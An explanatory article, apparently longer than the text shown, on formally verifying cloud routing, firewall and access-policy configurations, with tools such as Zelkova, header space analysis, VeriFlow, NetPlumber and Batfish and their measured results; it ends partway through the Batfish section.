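# Formal verification of cloud network and access-control configurations, and how far it can limit AI agents that change them

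## What is a cloud configuration, and what can be proved about one?

Cloud computing is the rental of computers, storage and networks over the internet. A company describes the servers and networks it wants, and who may use them, in text files or through a web console, and the provider's software builds them. This description is the company's cloud configuration. It includes the tables that route traffic, the firewall rules that block some of that traffic, and the permissions that determine who may read or change what. One wrong line can expose a customer database to the whole internet, even if every program involved works as intended.

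Formal verification means using mathematical proof, rather than testing, to establish facts about a system. For a cloud configuration, such a fact might be "no connection from the internet can reach this machine" or "nobody outside the company can read this folder". Programs now prove many such statements automatically, often in well under a second.

### A running example

*Example*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, describes a common layout for a website with a database. A simplified version has one private virtual network with two subnets, which are ranges of addresses inside the network. Web servers sit in one subnet and database servers in the other. A storage bucket, which is a container for files, holds the site's pictures and the database's nightly backups.

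| | Web subnet (10.0.0.0/24) | Database subnet (10.0.1.0/24) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routes | 10.0.0.0/16: stay inside the network; 0.0.0.0/0: go to the internet gateway | 10.0.0.0/16: stay inside the network; storage addresses: take a private link to the storage service |
| Firewall, inbound | ports 80 and 443 from anywhere | port 3306 from the web servers |
| Firewall, outbound | port 3306 to the database servers | ports 80 and 443 to anywhere |

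In an address range such as 10.0.0.0/24, the number after the slash is how many leading bits of the address are fixed. So this range covers 256 addresses, and 0.0.0.0/0 covers every IPv4 address. A port is a number that identifies a service on a machine. Ports 80 and 443 are for web traffic, 3306 is for MySQL databases, and 22 is for SSH, the usual protocol for remote login.

A route pairs a range of destinations with a next step. If two ranges both contain the destination, the narrower one applies, so a packet from a web server to 10.0.1.5 stays inside the network even though the internet route also covers that address. Firewall rules then decide whether the packet may pass. *Infrastructure security in Amazon VPC* compares the two kinds that AWS offers. A security group applies to individual machines. It holds only allow rules, their order doesn't matter, and replies to an allowed connection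 pass automatically. The rules in the table are security group rules. A network access control list applies to a whole subnet and can also hold deny rules. AWS checks its rules in numerical order until one matches, so a rule that denies remote logins has no effect if an earlier rule allows all traffic.

These settings interact. The outbound rule for the database servers allows web traffic to any address, but the servers cannot contact the internet because their route table has no route to it. If an engineer adds such a route and gives one server a public address, perhaps to download an update, that server can send data anywhere on the internet, even though no firewall rule has changed. A reviewer who read only the firewall rules, or only the new route, could easily miss this change in access.

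The bucket is in neither subnet. It belongs to a storage service that takes requests over the internet, so its protection comes mainly from an access policy, a set of allow and deny rules that determine who may do what to which resource, under which conditions. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes how AWS evaluates a policy. AWS denies requests by default. An allow rule can permit a request, but a matching deny rule overrides every allow rule. Suppose the bucket's policy has two allow rules: the database server may read and write files whose names begin with "backups/", and anyone may read files whose names begin with "images/".

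### Data plane and control plane

A router's data plane consists of the forwarding tables and filters that decide what happens to each packet. Its control plane consists of the routing protocols that compute those tables. In the running example, the customer writes the routes by hand, so the step from configuration to data plane is short. In a network of physical routers, engineers may instead set link costs and preferences, and the routers exchange messages to work out their own tables, which may change whenever a link fails. A configuration can therefore contain an error that appears in the data plane only after a link fails. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes Batfish, a tool that simulates this computation so that engineers can inspect the resulting data plane before they apply a change.

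The terms have a second meaning in cloud computing. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces them to routers but applies "control plane" to the interfaces through which customers create, change and delete resources. Launching a server is a control-plane action in that sense, though it has little to do with routing protocols. "Management interface" is a clearer name for these interfaces, and it leaves "control plane" for the routing protocols.

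### Testing one packet, proving something about all of them

Engineers often check whether the internet can reach a database by sending a packet to the database server from outside the network, using a small program such as ping or traceroute, and seeing whether anything comes back. If nothing does, they have tested only one packet, from one source, on the path the network used at that moment.

There are too many possible packets to test them all. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues, 2019) represents a packet by its protocol, two addresses and two ports, which take 104 bits. That allows about 2 × 10³¹ packets, and sending a billion of them every second would take about 640 trillion years. Access requests are even harder to test exhaustively because they contain the names of files and users, and there is no short list of possible names.

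A proof avoids the enumeration, just as algebra lets us establish that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1 without trying numbers. A verification tool treats the packet or request as an unknown, works out the conditions the configuration places on it, and checks whether any value could satisfy them all.

A property is a precise claim about a configuration that a tool can prove or refute. A property that must hold at all times is also called an invariant. The tool works on a model, and Backes and colleagues build their network model from a specification and a snapshot. The specification describes how the cloud's components behave in general, such as how a route table directs traffic and in which order a firewall applies its rules. The snapshot records one customer's configuration at one moment, including its subnets, routes and machines. Every edit to the configuration makes the old snapshot out of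 date, while the specification needs revision only when the provider changes its services.

When a property fails, a good tool produces a counterexample, a concrete packet or request that violates it. "A packet from 198.51.100.7 to port 3306 on the database server gets through" is far more useful to an engineer than "the check failed". Showing that a property fails also takes less evidence than showing that it holds. For example, Amazon's storage service labels each bucket "public" or "not public". *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief, defines a bucket as public if its policy allows some public request, and not public if it denies all of them. One successful public request therefore proves that a bucket is public, but no number of refused requests can prove that it isn't.

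A check is sound if it never reports that a property holds when the property fails in the model. Many reasonable-looking checks are unsound. Some AWS customers wrote scripts that searched their policies for suspicious patterns, such as a lone asterisk, which matches every name. Such a script would miss a rule that opens "b*", which exposes the backups just as fully. In their paper on access policies, Backes and colleagues also criticize an earlier academic checker because it examined requests only up to a fixed size, so it would miss violations that involve larger requests. A sound check can still raise false alarms, and one that rejected every configuration would be sound but useless. Soundness is also relative to the model, so a sound check on an outdated snapshot can give the wrong answer about the live network.

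### Datalog, decision diagrams and SMT solvers

Most of the tools rest on one of three techniques.

Datalog is a logic language in which rules derive new facts from given facts until nothing new follows. Backes and colleagues use it to find chains of remote logins. Their rule canSshTunnel(I1, I2) ← canSshTunnel(I1, I3) ∧ canSshTunnel(I3, I2) means that if one machine can reach a second, and the second can reach a third, then the first can reach the third. Another rule covers direct logins. If an engineer's laptop can log in to a web server, and the web server can log in to a database server, Datalog derives that the laptop can reach the database server, although no single firewall rule connects the two. The process always stops because the number of machines is finite.

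A binary decision diagram, or BDD, is a compact graph that represents a true-or-false function of many bits. Each node tests one bit and has two branches, and every path ends at "true" or "false". The set of all packets with destination port 22 contains about 3 × 10²⁶ packets, but its graph needs just 16 nodes, one for each bit of the port number, because the other 88 bits make no difference. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992) explains that once the order of the bits is fixed, two equal functions always have the same fully reduced graph. A tool can therefore find out whether any packet gets through a series of filters by combining their graphs and checking whether the result is the single node "false". The order of the bits can greatly affect the graph's size. Bryant gives the example of a function that checks whether both bits are 1 in any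 of several pairs. For 16 pairs, the graph has 32 nodes if each bit comes next to its partner, and 131,070 if all the first bits come before all the second ones.

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over strings, numbers and bits can be made true. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) begins with a puzzle about two people's ages. In ten years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. Given a + 10 = 2b and b + 22 = 2a, the solver returns a = 18 and b = 14. For some other sets of constraints it reports that no solution exists, and this result can be used as a proof. To prove that a conclusion follows from some assumptions, one gives the solver the assumptions and the negation of the conclusion. If nothing satisfies both, the conclusion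 follows from the assumptions.

Take the bucket. Write p for the person or machine making a request, a for the action and r for the file. The policy allows a request exactly when

(p = database server ∧ (a = read ∨ a = write) ∧ r begins with "backups/") ∨ (a = read ∧ r begins with "images/").

The property is that only the database server can read a backup, so its negation is a = read ∧ r begins with "backups/" ∧ p ≠ database server. The first half of the policy contradicts p ≠ database server, and the second half contradicts r begins with "backups/". The formula therefore has no solution, and the property holds for every possible request. If someone shortens the pattern "images/*" to "*", which matches any file, the formula has a solution, such as p = a stranger, a = read, r = "backups/monday". This solution is a counterexample to the property. Zelkova, AWS's tool for access policies, works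 on this principle.

### Why configurations are easier to verify than programs

Verification of ordinary software has a long history but a fairly modest record in industry. *One-Click Formal Methods* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of this to the need for a mathematical model of the system, which is expensive to write by hand and falls out of date as soon as the system changes. In the cloud, the description already exists, because the provider's interfaces are computer-readable and the configuration a customer submits through them governs the system. Someone still has to formalise what each setting means, but the cost of that work is spread over everyone who uses the platform.

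Configurations are also easier to reason about than programs because of what they contain. A loop in a program may run a million times or forever, depending on the input. Proving something about the loop requires finding a statement that stays true through every pass, and there is no general method for finding one. An access policy is a finite, declarative list of rules that describe which requests are acceptable, with no steps or loops. Its whole meaning fits into one formula, which is true of a request when some allow rule matches it and no deny rule does. An ordered firewall list needs a slightly longer formula (the first rule matches and allows, or the first does not match and the second matches and allows, and so on), but that formula is also finite. The control plane is harder because routers revise their tables in response to one another's messages, which is much more like a running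 program. Brown and colleagues found real networks whose routes never settled unless the simulation controlled the order of events.

These questions can still be hard in the worst case. AWS's policy language has two wildcards, the asterisk for any run of characters and the question mark for exactly one. Backes and colleagues point out that these make the question Zelkova answers PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method solves all of them, so some short policies would probably take a solver longer than anyone could wait. People seldom write such policies, and 99% of the questions Zelkova received took less than 160 milliseconds. But that figure comes from ordinary customers' policies,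 and a policy designed to be difficult could take much longer.

### Origins

The idea of computing reachability, that is, whether some packet can travel from one given place in a network to another, from configuration files alone goes back to 2005 and to Xie, Greenberg and colleagues, in *On Static Reachability Analysis of IP Networks*. Routes and packet filters look like different things, and their insight was to turn the first into the second. A router with no route to some destination behaves as if it had a filter that drops every packet for that destination. After this translation each link has a single set of packets that it lets through. The packets that can cross a whole path are those in the intersection of the sets along it, and the packets that can get from one router to another are the union over all the paths:

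R(i, j) = ⋃ (paths from i to j) ⋂ (links on the path) F(link).

A standard graph algorithm computes this in a number of set operations proportional to the cube of the number of routers, which is practical for networks of up to about a thousand routers. Because the routes in force vary with link failures and with what neighbouring networks announce, Xie and colleagues defined two bounds. The upper bound contains every packet that the network could deliver under some circumstances, and the lower bound contains those it will deliver under all the circumstances considered. Proving isolation requires the upper bound. Where they had to approximate it, they preferred to overestimate, because they considered a false alarm about a leak much better than a missed leak.

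Their example is a company with two sales offices, each linked to the central office through a filter that lets database traffic pass only if it comes from that sales office's own accounting machines. The operators plan two backup links. The lower bound shows that these would not work as backups for database traffic, because if the first office lost its main link, its database traffic would have to go through the second office's filter, which would drop it. The upper bound shows that some traffic the second office's filter is meant to stop could get out over a backup link. Ping would have found neither problem unless someone deliberately cut a working connection. Xie and colleagues left experiments on real networks for later, and could treat firewalls that remember earlier connections only by analysing separate cases. They also gave up on reproducing each router's exact behaviour, because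 they had counted more than 200 software versions in 31 networks.

A cloud provider does not face that last obstacle in the same form, since it runs the virtual network itself and can consult the people who built it. Its customers also need the answers repeatedly. Backes and colleagues observe that networks on AWS tend to start small and then accumulate machines and rules for years, while customers, and often regulators, want the original guarantees to keep holding. The card-payment industry's security standard, for example, has network-access requirements that AWS must document for its own services. According to All Things Distributed, a large company would need months or even years to confirm all its data paths by hand, by which point the configuration will have changed many times. AWS therefore runs its checks continuously, and its auditing service, AWS Config, calls Zelkova whenever a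 customer creates a resource or edits the policy attached to it.

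## How can all possible packets be checked at once?

Xie and colleagues worked out how to compute reachability from configuration files, but they did not test their method on a real network. *Monitoring and Verifying Network Behavior Using Data-Plane State* (Khurshid, 2015) describes Anteater, a tool that Khurshid and five others published in 2011 and ran on a large university's network. Anteater collects the routers' forwarding tables and translates them and the property being checked into a logical formula. It then passes the formula to a SAT solver, which is like an SMT solver but handles only true-or-false variables, not strings and numbers.

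Anteater found 23 bugs in the university's network, which had 178 routers serving more than 70,000 machines. One was a loop between two routers that had gone unnoticed for over a month. The first router sent all traffic for 130.126.244.0/22, a range of 1,024 addresses, to the second. The second had more specific routes for only half of those addresses and sent everything else back to the first by default, so packets for the other half went back and forth.

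A SAT solver returns one offending packet at a time. To find all the violations, Khurshid and his co-authors had to exclude known ones and rerun the solver until it found no more. But an engineer often wants the whole set of packets, for example to see exactly which traffic can reach a server. Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown compute that set directly in *Header Space Analysis* (2012).

### Headers as points in a space

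A packet's header is the part in front of the data and holds fields such as addresses and ports. Header space analysis ignores the fields and treats the header as a row of L bits, and so as a point in the space {0,1}ᴸ. With three bits, we can picture the eight possible headers as the corners of a cube, where the four that begin with 1 are the corners of one face.

A wildcard expression describes such a face. It is a row of L symbols, each of them 0, 1 or x, where x stands for either value. With 4-bit headers, 1xxx is the set of eight headers that begin with 1, and xxxx is the set of all sixteen. Any set of headers is a union of wildcard expressions. Four operations on these sets are enough for the rest of the method:

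| Operation | How it works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intersection | Compare bit by bit. An x gives way to the other symbol. If a 0 meets a 1, the result is empty. | 1xxx ∩ xx01 = 1x01; 10xx ∩ 11xx = ∅ |
| Union | Keep both expressions, and merge them where possible. | 10xx ∪ 11xx = 1xxx; 00xx ∪ 11xx stays as it is |
| Complement | For each fixed bit, write an expression with that bit flipped and x everywhere else. | complement of 10xx = 0xxx ∪ x1xx |
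| Difference | Intersect the first set with the complement of the second. | 1xxx − 10xx = 1xxx ∩ (0xxx ∪ x1xx) = 11xx |

Difference can also test containment, since A lies inside B exactly when A − B is empty. Intersection takes very little computation. If a program stores 0 as 01, 1 as 10 and x as 11, it can intersect two expressions with a single bitwise AND. If any symbol in the result is 00, the intersection is empty.

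Because the method attaches no meaning to the bits, it works for any protocol, including ones not yet invented. But it assumes that devices ignore the data after the header. If a device inspects that data, as an intrusion detector does, L has to cover the whole packet.

### Devices as functions

Each device becomes a transfer function, which takes a header h that arrives on port p (here a port is a socket on the device, rather than the number of a service) and returns the headers and ports that come out:

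T(h, p) = {(h₁, p₁), (h₂, p₂), …}

A router looks up the destination and returns the same header on the correct outgoing port. A firewall returns the empty set for packets it drops. A device that translates addresses returns a changed header, and one that copies packets to several places returns several header-port pairs. Another function, Γ, represents the cables. It takes a packet at one end of a link and returns it unchanged at the other.

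To find out what can get from a to b, we start with the set of all headers at a, apply the functions of the devices and links along a path one after another, and take the union over all paths:

R(a → b) = ⋃ (paths from a to b) Tₙ(Γ(Tₙ₋₁(… Γ(T₁(h, p)) …)))

Suppose a sender is connected to a receiver through device A and then device B. Device A drops packets matching 10xx and forwards everything else. Device B forwards packets matching 1xxx and drops everything else.

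1. The sender can send anything, so the set starts as xxxx.
2. After A, the set is xxxx − 10xx = 0xxx ∪ x1xx.
3. B intersects both parts with 1xxx. The first part becomes empty and the second becomes 11xx.

So exactly the four headers in 11xx arrive. An empty set would have proved that no packet from this sender can reach the receiver, provided the functions describe the devices correctly.

The next step is to trace the result back to the sender using the inverse of each function. The inverse of T takes a set of outgoing packets and returns all the incoming packets that could have produced them. In this example nothing changes the headers, so going back through B and A gives 11xx again. But suppose B also sets the second bit to 0, as an address translator might. The receiver then gets 10xx, the same set that A drops. The inverse of B maps 10xx to 1xxx, because B discards the original value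 of the second bit. The inverse of A then leaves only 11xx, because A drops the rest. The basic formula of Xie and colleagues, which intersects the filters along a path, cannot describe this case because it assumes that the header stays the same on the way.

In the worst case, a set of packets described by R₁ expressions can become up to R₁ × R₂ expressions after passing through a device with R₂ rules, and the next device can split each of those again. Kazemian and colleagues argue that this seldom happens in practice, because networks exist to connect things and the rules in the core are usually broader than those at the edge. If each expression matches only a few rules at each device, the running time is proportional to dR², where d is the largest number of devices on a path and R is the largest number of rules in a device.

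### Loops and leaks

To find loops, the program injects the set xxxx at every port in turn and follows it through the network. If any part of the set comes back to the port where it started, there is a loop.

Some loops end by themselves, because a device along the way changes the header and the packet takes a different route the second time. To tell these apart from endless loops, the program traces the returning packets backwards to find the headers they started with. If packets start as 1xxx and return as 11xx, every returning packet belongs to the set that loops, so it will loop forever. If they return as 0xxx, none of them will loop again. When the two sets overlap only in part, the program repeats the test on the overlap. The set shrinks each time, so the test always finishes.

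The same operations can check isolation. Operators often divide one physical network into slices, each a set of headers reserved for one group of users, with its own forwarding rules. Kazemian and colleagues give the example of two health-care providers that share equipment but are forbidden by law to read each other's patient data. Suppose the first provider owns 10xx and the second owns 11xx. These sets don't intersect, but a rule in the first slice that sets the second bit to 1 would turn 10xx into 11xx and move packets into the second slice. To find such leaks, the program applies the first provider's transfer function to all the headers it owns at each port and intersects the output with every other slice. Any overlap is a leak. The program doesn't need to trace long paths, because a packet can only leave its slice if a rule at some port moves it out.

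### The Stanford backbone

The authors tested their program on the backbone of Stanford University, which had 14 routers for the different parts of the campus, 10 switches, and 2 routers that connected the campus to the internet. Together they held more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 filter rules. Most of the entries were redundant. Four routers kept a separate entry for every internet network they knew of, although all these entries pointed the same way. The program compressed the total to about 4,200.

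Building the model took 151 seconds on a laptop, and a reachability test then took 13 seconds on average. One test, of traffic from the student dormitories to the computer science department, confirmed that every restriction described in the administrator's comments was in force. Searching for loops from 30 ports took 560 seconds. The program found endless loops for packets to ten addresses, all caused by an interaction between two virtual networks that were each free of loops on their own. (Packets carry a counter that eventually stops them, but until then they waste capacity.) By design, the model left out the locations that switches learn from passing traffic, so these loops might appear only after a learned entry expired.

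They also simulated a typing error. Stanford owned 171.64.0.0/14 but did not use all of it, and a rule on the backbone routers dropped packets for the unused addresses. With /16 typed instead of /14, the rule covered only a quarter of the range. Packets for the unused addresses it missed followed the default route to the internet provider, which sent them straight back. The program found this loop and traced it to the faulty line.

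Some old filter rules at Stanford survived only because the current managers were afraid to remove them. With a model, they can see the effect of a deletion before making it. But a ten-minute check is too slow for a network that changes constantly, and checking periodic snapshots misses any fault that appears and disappears between two of them.

### Checking one rule at a time

Most changes affect few packets, so it should be possible to check only those. The faster tools do this by grouping packets that every device treats alike. In the example with devices A and B, the sixteen headers fall into three groups:

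| Headers | Device A | Device B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0xxx | forward | drop |
| 10xx | drop | forward |
| 11xx | forward | forward |

These groups are called equivalence classes. Two packets belong to the same class if every device in the network takes the same action on both, so one check per class covers every packet. Horn, Kheradmand and Prasad (2019), in *A Precise and Expressive Lattice-theoretical Framework for Efficient Network Verification*, explain why this is faster than header space analysis. The original header space program stores sets in the form "these expressions minus those" and delays the subtraction as long as it can, because subtracting takes a lot of computation, but the delay creates extra work too. When the classes are computed in advance, the subtraction is already done.

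VeriFlow, the second tool in Khurshid's thesis, works out only the classes that a new rule touches. It is meant mainly for software-defined networks, where a central controller program writes the forwarding rules of all the switches. VeriFlow sits between the controller and the switches and intercepts each rule. Suppose the new rule covers 11.0.0.0/8 and an existing rule covers 11.1.0.0/16. Together they split the new rule's addresses into three classes, which are those below 11.1.0.0/16, those in it, and those above it. A rule for 12.1.0.0/16 doesn't overlap with the new one, so VeriFlow ignores it. To find the overlapping rules quickly, VeriFlow keeps all rules in a tree that branches on each bit of the header into 0, 1 and "either". For each affected class, it builds a graph of where the switches send those packets, and an ordinary graph search finds any loop or dead end. If a rule breaks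 a property, VeriFlow can refuse it or raise an alarm.

Khurshid simulated a network of 172 routers, filled its tables from a set of 5 million real internet routes, and replayed 90,000 real route updates. VeriFlow checked each change in 0.38 milliseconds on average, and 97.8% of them in less than a millisecond, because 94.5% of the updates affected a single class of packets. The slowest check took 159 milliseconds. This version assumed that packet headers never change in transit. A later version that handles rewriting took 0.59 milliseconds on average.

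Link failures are much harder to check. When Khurshid removed the 381 links in use one by one, 254 of the removals affected more than 1,000 packet classes each, and checking a removal took 1.15 seconds on average. A verifier can't prevent a link from failing, so here it can only raise an alarm afterward.

*Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, 2013) introduced NetPlumber in the same year as VeriFlow. NetPlumber reaches similar speeds in a different way. It keeps the header space method but stores all the intermediate results. Every forwarding rule is a node in a graph. An edge leads from one rule to another if a link joins their devices and some packet that leaves the first rule matches the second. The program injects the set of all headers at a source and stores the set that arrives at each node. Probes at chosen places test the arriving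 sets against a property. When a rule changes, NetPlumber recomputes only the flows that pass through it.

An example from the paper shows that deletions need checking too, because removing a rule can open a path. A switch has a rule that sends 1010xxxx out of port 2, and a broader, lower-priority rule that sends 10xxxxxx out of port 3. Further along the port 3 route, a second switch lets only 1010xxxx through. No packets get through by this route, because the first switch sends all 1010xxxx packets out of port 2. If someone deletes the first rule, those packets match the broader one instead, leave through port 3 and pass through the second switch, whose own rules have not changed.

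NetPlumber was tested on more than 143,000 rules from the network that connects Google's data centres. The test checked that all 52 data-centre switches could reach one another, which makes over 2,600 pairs. Building the graph took 33 seconds and the first full check about a minute. The differences from a snapshot taken six weeks later were then applied one rule at a time. The median check took 0.77 milliseconds, and the mean was 5.74 because a few default routes, which interact with many other rules, took about a second each. On the Stanford network the median was 0.05 milliseconds. Adding a link took seconds in every network tested.

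They did not know the order in which Google had made its changes, so they tried two orders. When they added all the new rules before deleting the old ones, the property held throughout. When they deleted the old rules first, some data centres lost contact with others partway through, although the network ended up in the same state.

### Finding the fewest classes

VeriFlow sometimes separates two classes of packets that every device treats alike. AP Verifier, which Yang and Lam published in 2013, avoids this by computing the smallest possible set of classes, called atomic predicates, in which no two receive the same list of actions. It stores the classes as BDDs, which Batfish also uses. APKeep, a tool from 2020, updates the atomic predicates as rules change and takes only tens of microseconds per rule. Delta-net, from 2017, stores ranges of addresses instead, which is even faster when rules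 match on a single address prefix but much slower when they match on several fields.

No representation is best for every network. Bjørner, Juniwal and colleagues (2016) designed *ddNF* for Microsoft's Azure data centres. It beat BDDs in their experiments, but in the worst case it is exponentially worse. BDDs also become slow when the description of a packet has many bits, because each node tests only one bit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed *NDD*, which puts another decision diagram on top of BDDs. Each of its nodes stands for a whole field, such as an address. They report a 100-fold speedup and offer *NDD* as a direct replacement for BDDs in existing verifiers.

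### Networks with thousands of devices

Tools that handle one rule at a time are slow when millions of rules arrive together, as happens when a data centre starts up or recovers from a major failure. *Flash* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) processes the updates in large blocks. Many updates in a block cancel out or have the same effect on the same packets, so Flash merges them before updating the classes. On data from a network with 6,016 nodes and 37 million rules, Flash built its model in 19 seconds, while Delta-net and APKeep had not finished after ten hours.

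The paper's headline figure, that Flash is 9,000 times faster, is the ten-hour cut-off divided by the 4 seconds Flash took on a second set of rules for the same kind of network. The authors had to write their own versions of both rival tools because the originals were not public. When all three tools split the packets into 112 parts, Flash's advantage over Delta-net fell to 71-fold on the rules that had taken Flash 4 seconds, and to 1.4-fold on those that had taken it 19 seconds. Delta-net was faster on several smaller networks. Still, Flash could check the large network from scratch in 21 seconds on four rented servers, for about seven cents.

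In a large network, some devices also always report late. A verifier that waits for them may be delayed by a minute, while one that doesn't may check a mixture of old and new tables. In one experiment with two link failures, simpler methods reported loops that disappeared once the remaining updates had arrived. Flash labels each update with the network state it was computed from, and reports an error only when no missing update could change the result. For example, if two routers have both settled and forward a packet to each other, the loop exists whatever the rest of the network does. When one switch reported 60 seconds late, Flash found a loop within 154 milliseconds in 68% of the trials.

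More recent work splits the checking into smaller parts. An earlier system, Libra, divided the network by address range and gave each range to a different machine, which fails when a device rewrites an address and the packet moves into another machine's range. *Scaling Data Plane Verification with Intent-based Slicing* (Chou, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) divides the network by property instead. Its program, Scylla, starts at the place a property mentions and loads only the rules that the relevant packets meet, usually a tiny part of the network. In one company's network of 5,260 devices, the longest path that any of 11 isolation checks followed had 6 devices. On the 7,767-device office network of a company with about 38,000 employees, checking a single property was 149 times faster than with a model of the whole network and used under 5% of the memory. But checking that a network has no loops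 involves every device, so each machine takes one region and passes a path to its neighbour when the path leaves that region.

*Switch as a Verifier* (2022) distributes the checking over the switches themselves. However, Wen, Abhashkumar and colleagues report in *Scaling Data Plane Verification via Parallelization* that existing methods fail on networks as large as that of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which is still growing steadily. They too use parallel computation.

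### Tables that do not exist yet

All these tools start from forwarding tables. The advantage is that the tables show what the routers will do with a packet, whatever the configuration files were meant to achieve. Khurshid and his co-authors examined 78 randomly chosen bugs in Quagga, an open-source program that runs routers, and judged that 67 could have visible effects in the tables. A tool that reads only the configuration would miss such bugs, because it assumes that the router software works.

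The disadvantage is that these methods need finished forwarding rules. In a software-defined network, the controller produces those rules, so VeriFlow and NetPlumber can check them before they reach the switches. Where routers compute their own tables, an engineer's edit changes the tables only once the edit is live, and by then any mistake already affects traffic. Kazemian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find a faulty entry but cannot determine how it got there, or how the tables will change when the next message arrives. To check the engineer's edit beforehand, a tool would first have to work out which tables the routers will compute.

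## How can a routing change be checked before it reaches the routers?

Routers that compute their own tables mostly use two protocols, OSPF and BGP. OSPF runs inside one organisation's network, where each link has a weight and every router computes the path with the lowest total weight to each destination. BGP runs mainly between organisations. A BGP router announces the prefixes (address ranges) to which it will carry traffic, and its neighbours apply filters that accept, reject or rank these announcements.

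The same configuration files can therefore produce different tables, depending on which links are working and what neighbouring routers announce. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues, 2015) calls these conditions the environment. The paper introduced Batfish, which takes the files and an environment, computes the tables the routers would arrive at, and uses them to find packets that would violate a property. Earlier tools that read configuration files looked for common mistakes, such as a connection set up at only one end, but could not determine whether a mistake would affect traffic.

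### One faulty filter in four stages

Fogel and colleagues explain the method with a small example based on a real university network. Routers n1, n2 and n3 are all linked to one another. A customer owns the prefixes 2.2.2.0/24 and 3.3.3.0/24 and has two routers, c1 linked to n2 and c2 linked to n1, so that each link can back up the other. Both n1 and n2 have a filter that lists the prefixes they will accept from the customer, but the filter on n2 omits 3.3.3.0/24.

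Nothing goes wrong at first. Router n2 rejects c1's announcement of 3.3.3.0/24, but n1 accepts the one from c2, and all traffic for the prefix goes through n1. But if the link between n1 and c2 fails, nobody can reach 3.3.3.0/24.

In the parsing stage, Batfish translates the files, which may be in several router manufacturers' languages, into one vendor-neutral model. In the 2015 version, this model was a list of Datalog facts. For example, OspfCost(n1, int1_2, 1) records that n1's connection to n2 has a cost of 1. The filter on n2 becomes facts that mention only 2.2.2.0/24. No error shows up at this stage, because a filter with a single prefix is legal.

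*Simulation.* Batfish uses Datalog rules to describe how the protocols work. Each router starts with the routes it knows directly, passes them to its neighbours, and picks the best of those it receives. If several protocols offer a route to the same prefix, the router picks the one whose protocol ranks highest in its configuration, and uses cost to break ties. It may also pass the winning route from one protocol into another, which can change its neighbours' choices. Batfish therefore applies the rules repeatedly until they produce nothing new, a state called a fixed point. With every link up, n1 has a route to 3.3.3.0/24 through c2, and the other routers reach the prefix through n1. In an environment where the link between n1 and c2 is down, none of them has a route.

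*Verification.* One of the properties that Batfish checks by default is failure consistency. If E is the normal environment and E′ is the same environment with one failure, then for every packet header H and every starting router S

accepted_E(H, S) ⇒ accepted_E′(H, S).

Batfish passes the tables and the negation of this formula to a solver, which returns a counterexample, such as a packet from n3 to 3.3.3.1.

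To explain the result, Batfish sends this packet through its model and records every route and filter rule it meets. In the normal environment the packet follows a route through n1 to c2, but after the failure no route matches it. The Datalog engine keeps all the intermediate facts, so the engineer can query which announcements of 3.3.3.0/24 the routers rejected and trace the problem to the filter on n2.

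The example contains another error, which shows up even when every link works. An internal network, 10.0.0.0/24, is attached to n2, and n3 has a rule that drops packets for it to keep outsiders away. n1 receives routes to this network from both routers at the same cost, so it splits the traffic between them, and n3 drops its share. A user whose connection fails will probably get through on the next try, so nobody may ever report the fault. Batfish finds it by checking multipath consistency, which requires that the network either deliver a packet on all its possible paths or drop it on all of them.

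### Two university networks

Fogel and colleagues tested Batfish on the networks of two large universities, whose operators knew of no errors in them. The first had 21 core routers and treated 52 departments and other units as customers. The second had 17 routers that joined a main campus to its satellites. Besides the two properties above, they checked the first network for destination consistency, which means that if a customer's own connection disappears, no other customer should start to receive its traffic.

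| Network | Property | Violations | Operators called them undesirable | Operators fixed them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Multipath consistency | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| First | Failure consistency | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| First | Destination consistency | 55 | 55 | 1 |
| Second | Multipath consistency | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Second | Failure consistency | 77 | 18 | 0 |

One of the multipath violations was serious. Someone had misspelled a filter's name on a Cisco router, and these routers accept every announcement when the filter doesn't exist. The department on the other side could have drawn in traffic going to other departments, or from them to the internet. The operators fixed one of the destination violations, which would have let the student dormitories take over an academic department's traffic. They already knew about the others, which involved units under a common administration.

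The failure violations were less clear-cut. In the second network they fell into 26 groups. The operator had deliberately accepted 14 of these, in some cases because a backup link cost too much. Another five came from a wrong assumption in Batfish about how virtual networks map to physical ports. The remaining seven were unexpected weaknesses that required new hardware to fix. Failure consistency is a guess at what operators want, so a violation may be intentional.

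The main drawback was speed. Computing the tables took 238 minutes for the first network and 37 for the second. Checking failure consistency on the first network requires a separate set of tables for each of 199 possible failures, which would take about a month on one machine, although the work can be split across many.

### Why Batfish dropped Datalog

Brown and colleagues, who turned Batfish into an industrial tool, kept its four stages but heavily revised parsing and completely rewrote the other three. They give three reasons for abandoning Datalog.

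The first was that routing policies can contain arithmetic and text-matching patterns, which are awkward or impossible to write in Datalog. The 2015 version could not match patterns that covered more than two consecutive networks on a route.

Speed was another problem with Datalog. A Datalog program lists rules and leaves the order of evaluation to the engine, but in routing that order greatly affects speed. BGP's choices depend on the paths that OSPF finds inside the network, so it makes sense to finish OSPF first. The engine might instead compute BGP routes from partial OSPF results and then have to redo them. It also kept every discarded route in memory.

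Finally, some simulations never settled. Suppose two border routers both learn a route to the same outside prefix, and each prefers to send traffic through the other. If they act at the same time, both announce their outside route, both switch to the other's route, and both withdraw their own announcement because they no longer use the route they announced. That leaves each with only its outside route, and the cycle starts again. Real networks break out of the cycle because their routers are very unlikely to keep acting at the same instant.

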